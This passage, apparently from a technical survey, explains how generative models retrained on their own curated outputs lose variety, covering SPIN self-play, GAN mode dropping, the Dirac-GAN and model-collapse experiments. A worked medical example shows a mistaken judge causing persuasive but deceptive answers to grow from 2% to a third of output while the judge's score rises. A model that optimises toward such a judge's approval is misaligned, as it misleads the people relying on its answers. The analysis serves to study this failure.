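The last two columns start at the same frequency and end at opposite extremes because the chooser's slight preference for or against a rare behaviour determines whether it becomes common or disappears. Choosing from fewer outputs slows this change but doesn't alter the outcome. With two outputs to choose from, the favoured behaviour takes about 45 rounds to rise from 10% to more than half, instead of 22.

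When a model scores its own answers by their probability, rare answers lose probability much faster, because rarity itself lowers the score. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, their log probabilities differ by 2.2. With $\eta = 1$, a single round of sharpening cuts the rarer answer to 1.2%, a reduction that takes 22 rounds under the mildly biased chooser. This self-reward can never favor the rarer answer, though an outside chooser might.

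Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as planes, cats and ships. In each of ten rounds, a model generated 50,000 images and retrained on 2,500 of them, selected using an image classifier instead of a person. When the reward was the classifier's probability that an image showed a plane, the model's output collapsed to planes, as the theory predicts.

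A second experiment used the classifier's confidence as the reward, with no stated preference for any class. The class proportions still became more and more unequal, because the classifier recognises some classes more confidently than others. A chooser who picks only clear answers could similarly remove a dialect, or a kind of question whose honest answer is uncertain. Human choosers have their own biases. Ferbach and colleagues cite a warning from the makers of one dataset of rated images that their raters were mostly from Western, educated and rich societies.

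### Reference data in every round

Real training sets usually mix new model outputs with older material. Without any selection, mixing in a fixed reference distribution pulls the model toward that distribution. If a share $\alpha_t$ of round $t$'s data comes from the reference, the difference between the model and the reference is multiplied by $1-\alpha_t$ in that round. Zenil and colleagues show that the model still converges to the reference when this share falls to zero, provided it falls slowly enough. The difference vanishes in the limit with shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but half of it remains with shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on.

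Those results assume that the network can represent any mixture exactly. For networks that can't, Ferbach and colleagues prove that a model starting close to the best available fit returns to it, if that fit is close enough to the real data. Earlier work had proved this only when generated data made up less than a third of the total. Training without selection therefore ends at the reference data or the best available fit, so like exact SPIN, it can't produce a model that exceeds the demonstrations.

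With selection, the loop settles at a compromise between the reference data and the chooser's preferences. If $\rho$ is the share of reference data, the next policy is $\rho\,\pi_{\text{ref}}$ plus $1-\rho$ times the policy that selection alone would produce. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if training starts from the reference distribution and rewards vary, the average of $e^r$ stays above the reference average in every later round. The model therefore continues to exceed its reference data by the chooser's standard.

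They also prove a limit on how far the model can drift, but only when the curated share of the data is below $1/K$. With four images to choose from, that share must be less than a quarter, and it shrinks to zero as $K$ grows. Even without that condition, the mixing formula directly implies a cruder guarantee that every type of output keeps at least $\rho$ times its reference share. If half the data is reference data, a dialect that makes up 8% of the reference can't fall below 4%, whatever the chooser prefers.

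The actual share is often well above this floor. Take two types that are equally common in the reference data. In the large-$K$ limit, the favoured type's share $p$ settles where

$$p = \frac{\rho}{2} + (1-\rho)\,\frac{p\,e^{g}}{p\,e^{g} + 1 - p}$$

and $g$ is the reward gap. With half reference data and a gap of 0.1, the solution is 52.5%, so the disfavoured type keeps 47.5%. Without reference data it would have disappeared. The next table gives its final share for other mixtures.

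| Reference data in each round | Disfavoured type, gap 0.1 | Disfavoured type, gap 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 5% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 31% | 8% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 32.5% |

A small amount of reference data offsets much of a weak preference, because the preference takes dozens of rounds to build up and the reference data counteracts it in every round. Against a strong preference, the final share is not far above the floor. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with classifier confidence as the reward, using two-thirds real images kept the class proportions roughly even, and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

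### Tastes that follow the model

All of this assumes that choosers know what they like and never change their minds. In practice, people who spend time with a model's output may come to prefer it. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, cite earlier experiments in which opinionated writing assistants shifted their users' views, and they build this effect into the loop. Each output has a list of features, and users' taste is a set of weights $v_t$ on those features. The reward of an output measures how well its features match the current taste. After every round, taste moves a fraction $b$ of the way toward the average features of the new model's output, $\bar\varphi(\pi_{t+1})$:

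$$v_{t+1} = (1-b)\,v_t + b\,\bar\varphi(\pi_{t+1})$$

Without reference data, the process can settle on any single output. If the model produces only cat pictures and users have come to love cats, nothing pushes either to change, and the same is true of planes or ships. If users' tastes are fixed, the process settles on their favourite output, but if their tastes drift, the outcome can also depend on where the process began. Outputs with identical features are an exception to this lock-in on a single output, because users can't prefer one of them to another.

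Wei and colleagues describe the result as an early advantage that becomes permanent. But their theorem applies only when that advantage is very large. For categories with no features in common, it must already be true that one category makes up more than seven eighths of the output and that users' taste nearly matches it. The theorem doesn't predict which category will win when all of them start out equally common.

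With enough reference data, the loop has a single resting point instead of many, and it reaches that point from any start. The proof again needs strong conditions. Even when choosers are nearly indifferent, it requires more than five sixths of the data to be reference data. When choosers are as decisive as those in the paper's experiments, it requires curated outputs to make up less than one ten-billionth of the data. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their constants describe the worst case, and in the experiments the loop was stable with far larger shares of curated outputs.

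The main experiment retrained an image model for 20 rounds on outputs selected by a simulated chooser. At the start, the model produced the ten CIFAR-10 classes about equally often. Planes rose from about 10% to over 95% of the output when the chooser initially preferred planes, and cats became dominant when it initially preferred cats. When real images made up 90% of the training data in each round, the output stayed close to an even mixture in both runs. When they made up half, planes levelled off at around 50% of the output.

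A second type of image model shifted toward planes more slowly, reaching about 59% after ten rounds. Its pictures also became blurry, which made planes harder for the simulated chooser to recognise. The text experiment used GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, and news stories on four topics. When the initial preference was for sport, sports stories made up over 90% of the output by the tenth round. An initial preference for science and technology made those stories dominate in the same way. Reference data again kept the mix of topics steady.

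These experiments confirm the effect of selection better than the effect of drifting tastes. Taste moved only 1% of the way toward the model's output each round, so after 20 rounds the original taste still had 82% of the weight. When Wei and colleagues raised the drift to 30% per round, planes took over more slowly, because the model's output was still varied in the early rounds and users' taste at first became more varied too. Drift reinforces a takeover only once the takeover is well under way. No people took part in the experiments, and it is still unknown how quickly real tastes follow a model.

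### What reference data can and cannot protect

A developer can choose reference data to protect particular outputs. Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to keep at least 8% of the output while the chooser preferred planes. When half the data was an even mixture of real images, all four ended up below 8%. Their method found a reference set with 24% of each, and all four stayed above 8% even though this set made up only a third of the data. The mixing formula gives the same floor, since a third of 24% is 8%. But the method protects only the minority classes that someone lists, and the designed set contained no birds, cats, deer or dogs, so nothing in the theory keeps those from vanishing.

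Reference data also can't correct for bad selections. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, prove that when some selections go against users' real preferences, their average reward may stop rising, and that adding real data is not enough to prevent this. The medical example shows how much can go wrong when the judge is honest but mistaken. Here the demonstrations make up half of each round's data, and the judge's picks, in the large-$K$ limit, make up the other half.

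| Type of answer | Demonstrations | Guaranteed minimum | Final share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain and sound | 60% | 30% | 46.6% |
| Vague | 30% | 15% | 15.3% |
| Sound, in a minority dialect | 8% | 4% | 4.6% |
| Persuasive but deceptive | 2% | 1% | 33.5% |

The dialect survives just above its minimum. Deceptive answers grow from 2% to a third of the output, whereas without the demonstrations they would make up all of it. The judge's average score rises from 6.0 to 6.8, while the more careful reader's score falls from 6.0 to 4.2.

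## Evidence from GANs and adversarial imitation

Chen and colleagues ran SPIN for only four rounds, too few to show where longer training would lead. Since 2014, researchers have trained generative adversarial networks (GANs), mostly on images, using a game similar to SPIN's. In theory, a GAN ends up reproducing its training data exactly, but early GANs produced far less variety than their data contained, and some never converged. Better training methods later largely fixed these problems. SPIN should lose less variety than an early GAN, mainly because the demonstrations enter its loss directly.

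### The ideal game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set two neural networks against each other. The *generator* turns random numbers into an image. The *discriminator* takes an image $x$ and estimates the probability $D(x)$ that it came from the training data. The two networks push the same quantity in opposite directions:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_g}[\log(1 - D(x))]$$

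Here $p_g$ is the distribution of the generator's images. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator is $D(x) = p_{\text{data}}(x)/(p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x))$. If an image is three times as common in the data as in the generator's output, for example, $D(x)$ is 75%. Putting this discriminator into the game leaves the generator to minimise

$$-\log 4 + 2\,\text{JS}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_g)$$

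The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) averages the KL divergences from the two distributions to their midpoint, and it is zero only when they are identical. So the generator does best by matching the data distribution exactly, and the discriminator's best response is then to give every sample a 50% probability of being real. An ideal GAN, like exact SPIN, can therefore match its examples but not exceed them.

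Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training converges to this point, assuming that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and the generator's probabilities can change freely. In their experiments, they instead adjusted network parameters and gave the discriminator one step for each step of the generator. They warned that a generator trained too long against an outdated discriminator might turn many different random inputs into the same image, which they called "the Helvetica scenario".

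### How a generator can win with too little variety

*Mode dropping* means failing to produce some kinds of output that the data contains. The ideal game penalises it only lightly. In the earlier example, where a network drops 2% of its data, the Jensen–Shannon divergence rises to 1% of its maximum.

In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) describe how GAN training can go wrong when a single boundary separates all the real images from all the generated ones. The generator can then lower its loss by moving every image just past that boundary, and nothing in the loss makes it cover the many different real images that may lie on the other side.

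Arora, Ge and colleagues proved in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) that a discriminator of limited size may be unable to detect a loss of diversity. Suppose a generator produces only $m$ images, drawn at random from the true distribution, each equally often. Any one discriminator gives these images nearly the same average score as the whole distribution, just as a random poll resembles the electorate. They show that this holds for all discriminators with $p$ parameters at once if $m$ is roughly $p/\epsilon^2$, apart from constants and a logarithmic factor. Each discriminator's average score then differs by at most $\epsilon$ between the generator and the true distribution. Extra training images don't help, because the limit comes from the discriminator's size.

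With a million parameters and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives about 100 million images. That is far fewer than all possible photographs of faces, but far more than a typical training set contains. The theorem therefore shows that a loss of variety *can* go unnoticed, but not that real GANs suffer from it.

A discriminator with unlimited capacity could instead memorise the training images and reject everything else, including perfect new images. Arora and colleagues show that the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a smooth distribution and any finite sample from it is at its maximum.

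### The birthday test

Experiments can test whether real GANs lose variety in this way, but nobody can look through millions of images for repeats. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, got around this with the birthday paradox. Among 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible days. In general, if a sample of $s$ items has an even chance of containing a duplicate, the number of equally likely possibilities is at most about $s^2$.

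Their test draws $s$ images from the generator and has a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs. A person then checks whether any pair shows essentially the same image. Repeating this for different values of $s$ gives the sample size at which duplicates become likely.

The experiments used several GANs trained on CelebA, a set of over 200,000 celebrity photographs. For DCGAN, an early image GAN, a sample of about 400 generated faces had an even chance of containing a duplicate, which implies that it could produce at most about 160,000 distinct faces. A mixture of three DCGAN generators did no better. ALI, which also trains a network to map images back to the generator's random inputs, needed a sample of about 1,000, which implies about a million distinct faces. The closest training photographs looked different from the duplicated faces, so the generators had not simply memorised the data.

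A GAN trained with class labels on CIFAR-10 lost much more variety in some classes than in others, even though all ten classes have the same number of images in the dataset. Duplicates became likely in samples of 50 cars or 50 frogs, but planes, birds, deer and ships required samples of 500. Squaring these sample sizes gives an estimate of 2,500 distinct images for the least varied classes and 250,000 for the most varied, a hundredfold difference.

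The test has limits. If a generator produced one image 10% of the time and never repeated any other, the test would greatly underestimate its variety, though such a generator would clearly be faulty too. The program may also miss some duplicates, which would make the estimates too high. The test didn't work on an older type of model, the variational autoencoder, because its faces were too blurry to compare.

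Arora and Zhang also trained DCGANs with discriminators of different sizes. The estimated variety of their output grew almost in proportion to discriminator size before levelling off, much as the theory suggests. They call this a crude first test, and it covered only one network design.

### Circling the solution

Even a generator that can produce the right variety of outputs may never settle on it. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, showed why with the *Dirac-GAN*, an example in which the generator and discriminator have one parameter each. Every real data point is 0. The generator always outputs its parameter $\theta$, so it should end at $\theta = 0$. The discriminator, with parameter $\psi$, gives a number $x$ the score $\psi x$, where a high score marks $x$ as fake.

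Suppose $\theta$ starts at 1 and $\psi$ at 0. Positive numbers are fake, so the discriminator raises $\psi$, and the generator responds by lowering $\theta$. When $\theta$ reaches 0, $\psi$ is at its largest, so $\theta$ keeps falling. Once $\theta$ is negative, negative numbers are fake, so $\psi$ falls too. When $\psi$ becomes negative, $\theta$ starts to rise again. With infinitely small steps, $\theta^2 + \psi^2$ never changes, so the two players circle the solution forever.

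Real training takes steps of some size $h$. If both players move at once, the updates are

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - h g \psi, \qquad \psi \leftarrow \psi + h g \theta, \qquad g = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\theta\psi}}$$

Squaring and adding the new values shows that each step multiplies $\theta^2 + \psi^2$ by $1 + h^2 g^2$. This is greater than 1 for any learning rate, so the players spiral outwards. The table shows seven steps with $h = 1$, with and without a remedy described below.

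| Step | $\theta$, plain | $\psi$, plain | $\theta$, with penalty | $\psi$, with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 1.14 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 5 | −0.50 | 1.38 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 6 | −1.42 | 1.05 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 7 | −2.28 | −0.11 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

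Without the remedy, the generator nearly reaches the solution at step 4, but by step 7 it is more than twice as far away as when it started. Mescheder and colleagues found that when the players took turns instead, they moved in a stable cycle, which never reaches the solution either.

On the ideal circle, the average of $\theta$ over a full lap is 0, because every positive value has a matching negative one. The outward spiral lacks this symmetry. Even on the circle, the last iterate is usually wrong, although the average is right. Storing every generator and choosing one at random for each output wouldn't help much, since the outputs would average 0 but would hardly ever *be* 0. Still, no discriminator of the form $\psi x$ could beat this mixture, because the best $\psi$ against it is 0. An average can thus win the game without resembling the data if the discriminator is too simple to detect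 the difference. The duality-gap theorem for self-play also concerns an average, so its usefulness similarly depends on which differences the reward player can express.

The circling happens because nothing flattens the discriminator once the generator has reached the data. A *gradient penalty* flattens it by penalising steep slopes. In the Dirac-GAN the penalty is $\frac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$, which subtracts $h\gamma\psi$ from $\psi$ at each step. The right-hand columns of the table use $\gamma = 1$, the value that removes the rotation near the solution. Mescheder and colleagues extended the result to general GANs, proving that penalised training converges if it starts close enough to the solution, takes small enough steps and uses a generator that can reproduce the data exactly. In the Dirac-GAN, adding noise to the data also led to convergence, but the Wasserstein GAN, a popular alternative,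 still failed to converge.

### What modern GANs fixed

Huang and colleagues' R3GAN combines two such penalties with a loss that compares images in pairs. The paired loss comes from Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *The relativistic discriminator* (2018). It depends on the difference between a real image's score and a generated image's score, rather than on each score separately. The generator can no longer get a low loss just by moving every image past a single boundary, because each generated image's score is compared with that of a real image. SPIN's loss has the same form, a logistic function of the difference between the demonstration's score and the score of the model's answer.

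Huang and colleagues tested the parts separately on Stacked MNIST, an image dataset with 1,000 equally common types. The two penalties apply to the discriminator's slope, one at real images and the other at generated images.

| Loss | Penalty on | Types produced | KL divergence from an even mix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classic | Real images only | Training diverged | – |
| Paired | Real images only | Training diverged | – |
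| Classic | Both | 693 | 0.93 |
| Paired | Both | 1,000 | 0.08 |

The theorem of Mescheder and colleagues covers only training that starts near the solution, so the failures with one penalty don't contradict it. Early in training, a discriminator can be flat around the real images and extremely steep around the generated ones. Training with the classic loss and both penalties was stable but still lost 307 of the 1,000 types. The remaining 693 were unevenly represented, since an even mix of them would have had a KL divergence of only 0.37.

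With a more modern network, R3GAN again produced all 1,000 types and reduced the divergence to 0.03. On photographs, Huang and colleagues measured recall, which estimates how much of the variety in real images a generator covers. R3GAN scored 0.59 on small ImageNet images, compared with 0.48 for an older GAN, BigGAN-deep, and about 0.63 for many diffusion models, which make images by removing noise in steps. *GAS* (2025) later used the loss to improve the sampling process of diffusion models.

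So adversarial training does not inevitably cause mode dropping. But the 1,000 types in this test were equally common, which makes it an easy test of whether a generator captures rare behaviour. A generator could produce all 1,000 and still miss something that appears in one image in 100,000. Huang and colleagues had also not yet tested R3GAN on high-resolution ImageNet pictures or large text-to-image tasks.

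Their results also show that a quality score can hide a loss of variety. On CIFAR-10, the earlier StyleGAN-XL scored slightly better than R3GAN on FID, a standard measure of how closely generated images match real ones (1.85 against 1.96, where lower is better). But its recall, which measures variety, was clearly worse, at 0.47 against 0.57.

### Divergences that cover and divergences that pick

When a model can't match its data exactly, the choice of divergence affects which errors it tends to make. The *forward* KL divergence, $\text{KL}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi)$, averages over the data, so it becomes very large if the model almost never produces something common in the data. Researchers call it *mode-covering*. The *reverse* KL divergence, $\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_{\text{data}})$, averages over the model's own outputs. It is called *mode-seeking* because it increases sharply when the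 model produces outputs that the data lacks, but only slightly when the model omits something.

Suppose 49.5% of demonstrations use one style, 49.5% use another and 1% are nonsense. A small model can either specialise, producing one style 98% of the time and the other style and nonsense 1% each, or blur the styles, producing each style 25% of the time and nonsense 50% of the time.

| Divergence | Specialised model | Blurred model | Preferred |
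| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward KL | 1.59 | 0.64 | Blurred |
| Reverse KL | 0.63 | 1.61 | Specialised |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.191 | 0.193 | Almost a tie |

A model that produces nonsense half the time would score better on forward KL than one that nearly drops a style. Coverage is therefore not always an advantage, especially for a model too small to represent all its data.

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning minimises the forward KL divergence to a target distribution, using demonstrations as samples from it. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li et al., 2026) shows that maximising reward plus an entropy bonus instead amounts to minimising the reverse KL divergence to a distribution that favours high rewards. Reward-based training has no samples from that distribution, which it would need to minimise the forward divergence, and getting them is infeasible when there are, for example, $10^{18}$ possible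 routes between 20 cities. The paper's method approximates the distribution within each small group of the model's answers. This raised average solution quality from 40.1% to 43.9% on a set of hard optimisation problems, but the approximate target still excludes any solution the model never samples.

### Imitation in control tasks

Adversarial imitation applies the GAN game to behaviour, such as the movements of a simulated robot. A reward network acts as the discriminator, and reinforcement learning trains the learner. Ho and Ermon introduced the best-known version, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in 2016. Li and colleagues, who placed SPIN in this family, list the divergence each method minimises. GAIL minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, as the original GAN does. Of two later methods, IQ-Learn minimises a $\chi^2$ divergence and LS-IQ minimises its mixed form.

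None of these divergences heavily penalizes a learner for omitting some of the expert's behaviour. Even the ordinary $\chi^2$ divergence from learner to expert, which has no upper limit, is only 0.02 if the learner drops 2% of that behaviour. Suppose several experts steer around an obstacle, most to the left and a few to the right. Under these divergences, a learner that can't represent both routes would receive little penalty for always going left, whereas forward KL would push it to keep some probability on the right, which might make it sometimes hit the obstacle.

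Reinforcement learning adds its own pressure towards a single technique. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a policy that chooses among outcomes with fixed rewards. Under idealised training, the ratio between the probabilities of outcomes $i$ and $j$ changes according to

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

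where $a$ is an outcome's reward minus the current average. If two outcomes are equally good and both beat the average, the more common one pulls ahead, because its own probability multiplies its update. An adversarial reward can counteract this. Once the learner goes left more often than the experts do, the reward network can lower the reward for going left. But it has to keep up with the learner, which is the same problem of timing that Goodfellow and colleagues described.

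Control research also supports the idea of a ceiling. In *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning*, Sikchi, Saran and colleagues (2022) treat GAIL and related methods as games with one fixed ranking, in which the expert always ranks above the learner. For their own version of the game, they prove a limit on the *absolute* difference between the expert's true performance and the learner's at equilibrium. This difference shrinks to zero as the training errors do, so when those errors are small, the learner can be neither much worse nor much better than the expert.

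Sikchi and colleagues add rankings of imperfect attempts to give the learner more information. They point out that even unlimited expert data wouldn't rank all possible behaviours, whereas preferences can. In self-play, a preference judge has the same advantage over a fixed set of demonstrations.

### How closely SPIN resembles a GAN

SPIN shares a GAN's ideal resting point but gets its training signal in a very different way.

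| Feature | GAN | SPIN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal resting point | The data | The demonstrations |
| Size of scores | Usually unlimited | Unlimited |
| Starting model | Untrained | Fine-tuned language model |
| Discriminator | A separate network | The log ratio of the new model to the previous one |
| Route from real examples to the generator | Through the discriminator | Directly through the loss |

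The last row matters most for variety. A GAN's generator learns only from the discriminator's scores for the generator's own images, so it gets no direct signal from a kind of image it never produces. The answer from the earlier example makes up 30% of the demonstrations, but the model gives it once in a million tries. In 50,000 samples from the model, the answer has a 95% chance of never appearing. In 50,000 demonstrations, it appears about 15,000 times, and SPIN trains on all of them.

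*On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models* (Goodfellow, 2014) analysed a very similar method a decade before SPIN. A model is trained to distinguish real data from the output of a copy of itself, and the copy is replaced after every step. Goodfellow proved that the expected gradient is exactly half that of maximum likelihood, the objective of supervised fine-tuning. SPACE uses a classifier of the same form but replaces the copy once per round. SPIN's gradient also starts each round in the direction of supervised fine-tuning.

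Goodfellow proved that no discriminator can give a GAN's generator this gradient under the game's rules. Maximum likelihood would have to weight each generated sample by $p_{\text{data}}/p_g$, which is 300,000 for the neglected answer in the example. The best GAN discriminator gives that answer a score of only about 12.6. The larger weight would restore the answer much faster, but a signal that depends on one sample in a million is too erratic to use. SPIN avoids this trade-off because its examples come from the data.

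The form of SPIN's discriminator also removes the cause of the Dirac-GAN's circling. A GAN's discriminator carries its slope from one step to the next, so it keeps pushing the generator after the generator has reached the data. SPIN's scores measure change since the start of the round, so they all return to zero when a new round begins. If the model matches the demonstrations at that point, the expected push is zero. SPIN can still overshoot because a small $\lambda$ makes each round overcorrect when it is solved exactly.

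However, using one model for both roles limits what the discriminator can detect. A separate discriminator could detect a fault that the generator can't yet correct. SPIN's discriminator can express only differences that the language model itself could produce, so neither player can detect a behaviour beyond the model's capacity.

Starting from a fine-tuned model makes the game easier than it is for an untrained image generator, whose first outputs are obviously fake, but it doesn't guarantee that the model already covers rare behaviour. The unbounded scores that self-play shares with GANs are more worrying. R3GAN became stable only when Huang and colleagues penalised the discriminator's gradient on both real and generated images. SPIF also applies its penalty to both demonstrations and model answers, but it limits the size of the reward rather than its gradient.

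### Which predictions carry over

The clearest lesson for SPIN is that we can infer little about a trained network from a proof about the ideal game. For example, Arora and colleagues' guarantee requires at least as many examples as the discriminator has parameters, up to a constant factor. SPIN's main experiment used 50,000 prompts to train a model with billions of parameters, so doing well on those demonstrations doesn't guarantee that the model matches the distribution they came from.

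SPIN is less likely to drop modes the way early GANs did, at least while its training stays close to supervised fine-tuning. The comparison with GANs fits preference-based self-play and curated retraining better, where the model must write a response before a judge can reward it.

Other GAN predictions remain untested for SPIN. Li and colleagues compared SPIN, SPACE and SPIF mainly on multiple-choice benchmarks, which could not reveal a loss of variety, just as FID did not for StyleGAN-XL. A more informative birthday test would be to draw several hundred answers to one open-ended prompt before and after self-play, and count how many it takes before two make essentially the same point. If that number halved, the effective number of distinct answers would have fallen to about a quarter. Repeating the test with models of different sizes would show whether variety grows with discriminator capacity,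 as it did for DCGAN.

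## Experiments with repeated training on synthetic data

A GAN's discriminator sees real images throughout training, but in some self-alignment loops the model learns only from its own text after the first round. Since 2023, researchers have studied similar loops in small language models and image generators. When each new batch of synthetic data replaces the previous one, models first lose rare outputs and then get worse overall. Keeping the original data prevents most of the damage, but a filter that favours some kinds of output can still reduce variety.

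### How sampling removes rare behaviour

Suppose a model shows some behaviour in 1 response out of 1,000, and its successor learns from 1,000 of its responses. The chance that none of them contains the behaviour is $(1 - 1/1000)^{1000}$, or about 37%. If the successor learns only from such a set and copies its frequencies exactly, neither it nor any later model can produce the behaviour. A behaviour that survives faces a similar risk in the next generation, so the chance that it has been lost rises to 53% after two generations, 73% after five and 84% after ten.

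The *average* frequency across runs stays at 1 in 1,000 because the behaviour becomes more common in the runs where it survives. Sampling does not depend on an output's quality. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a process must end with a single output, and that each output's chance of being the last one equals its original frequency. In the medical example, deception would have a 2% chance of becoming the only output, and the minority dialect would have an 8% chance.

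That end is many generations away. With 1,000 samples per generation, the chance that two random responses differ in type falls by only 0.1% per generation on average, so it takes about 690 generations to halve. A measure of overall diversity can therefore stay high long after the rarest behaviours have disappeared.

Quantities that vary continuously, such as the length of a reply, lose their spread in a similar way. Suppose each generation estimates a mean and a variance from $n$ samples, and the next generation draws from the normal distribution with that mean and variance. The variance estimate is right on average, but its errors multiply across generations. A variance that rises by half in one generation and falls by half in the next ends at 75% of its starting value. With 100 samples per generation, the typical variance falls by about 1% each time and reaches 36% of the original after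 100 generations. For any fixed sample size, the variance eventually goes to zero, while the mean drifts away from its true value.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) adds a bias towards typical, high-quality samples, which most developers favour. In the paper's normal-distribution model, this bias multiplies the variance by a factor $\lambda$ below 1 in every generation. With 100 samples, even a mild bias ($\lambda = 0.8$) leaves only about a tenth of the variance after ten generations, whereas sampling error alone leaves 90%.

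### Language and image models without fresh data

Shumailov and colleagues tested the loop on OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model. Fine-tuning it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, cut its perplexity on held-out articles from 115 to 34. The fine-tuned model then read each 64-token block of the training set and wrote the next 64 tokens, and these continuations became the next generation's training set. The prompts remained human-written throughout and only the responses were synthetic, as in an alignment loop that reuses its prompts.

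When Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained language models on synthetic text and kept none of the original data, performance worsened over nine generations. They report the decline as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which fits the baseline perplexity of 34 only if perplexity rose by that amount. The damage was minor when every generation's training data included a random 10% of the original data. Later models produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that the first model would almost never have produced. Given a passage about church towers, the ninth-generation model drifted into a list of jackrabbits in different colours.

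This experiment doesn't isolate sampling error. The models generated their continuations by beam search, which keeps several promising partial texts at each step to find a highly probable full text. Beam search is a form of sharpening, so it would have narrowed the data even with unlimited samples.

Alemohammad and colleagues deliberately varied the bias toward quality. They trained StyleGAN2, an image GAN, on 70,000 photographs of faces, and a diffusion model on 60,000 handwritten digits. They then trained each later generation from scratch on the same number of images produced by the previous one. Without the bias, quality and variety both fell within five generations, and a faint cross-hatched pattern in the faces grew stronger each time. With the bias, the images stayed sharp, but variety fell faster. After ten generations, the unbiased digits were illegible, while the biased ones were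 still realistic but showed almost only one version of each numeral. Selecting for quality can therefore reduce variety in a way that someone checking one output at a time would miss.

Adding the original photographs to each generation's training data slowed the decline. Adding *fresh* real data each time did more, as model quality then settled at a level that didn't depend on how good the first model was. In simulations, a modest amount of synthetic data helped because it carried information from the real data used to train earlier models. With biased sampling, too much synthetic data made the model worse than one trained only on real data.

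### Replacing old data or accumulating it

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories. They compared two methods, replacing the previous dataset with each new synthetic one or adding each new one to a pool that still contained the original stories. The table gives the average $-\log$ probability per token on held-out stories, where lower is better.

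| Model and setting | First model | Fourth, accumulating | Fourth, replacing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| Same, sampling at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 |
| Same, a fifth of the data | 2.56 | 2.28 | 3.21 |
| Same fifth, three passes over it | 1.99 | 1.87 | 2.62 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

A loss of 1.82 corresponds to a perplexity of about 6, a loss of 2.39 to 11, and a loss of 5.82 to nearly 340. In every row except the second, the models sampled at temperature 1, so replacement does harm even without beam search, though low-temperature sampling makes the harm much worse.

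The pool also gave later models more data to train on. As a control, Gerstgrasser and colleagues let the replacement sets grow to the same size as the pool, and the loss still rose, to 2.18 in the first setting. So the amount of data alone doesn't explain the difference.

Longer training is a likelier cause of the falling losses under accumulation than self-improvement. In the third row, three rounds of added synthetic stories lowered the loss from 2.56 to 2.28. Two extra passes over the original stories, with no synthetic data, lowered it to 1.99.

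Rare outputs can also disappear while average loss stays low. In a third set of experiments, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained variational autoencoders on celebrity faces. With accumulated data, the generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories. The model could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph of someone wearing them.

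Their theory uses linear regression, where each model fits a straight-line relationship and then produces noisy data for the next. Under replacement, every round adds the same amount of error. Under accumulation, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the pool, so its noise adds a hundredth as much to the squared error as it would under replacement. The total squared error is at most $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, times the first model's. The last column shows approximately what the same amount of real data would achieve.

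| Batches | Replace | Replace with ever larger batches | Accumulate | Real data only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

### Is replacement a fair test?

Critics of the collapse experiments say that nobody trains models this way. *Accumulating Data Avoids Model Collapse* attributes collapse to deleting past data in bulk, which doesn't happen to data from the web. *Collapse or Thrive* confirms that fully replacing past data causes collapse in three settings, including fine-tuning language models, and argues that careful handling of the data can contain the problem.

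The two sides disagree partly over wording. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that fixed real data only delays the decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the error level off in the same curves and count this as avoiding collapse. Both descriptions fit a model that gets worse for a while and then stops. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) observes that such loops level off no better than the first model. In the regression table, accumulation limits the damage, but after ten batches the error is still about 15 times what real data would have given.

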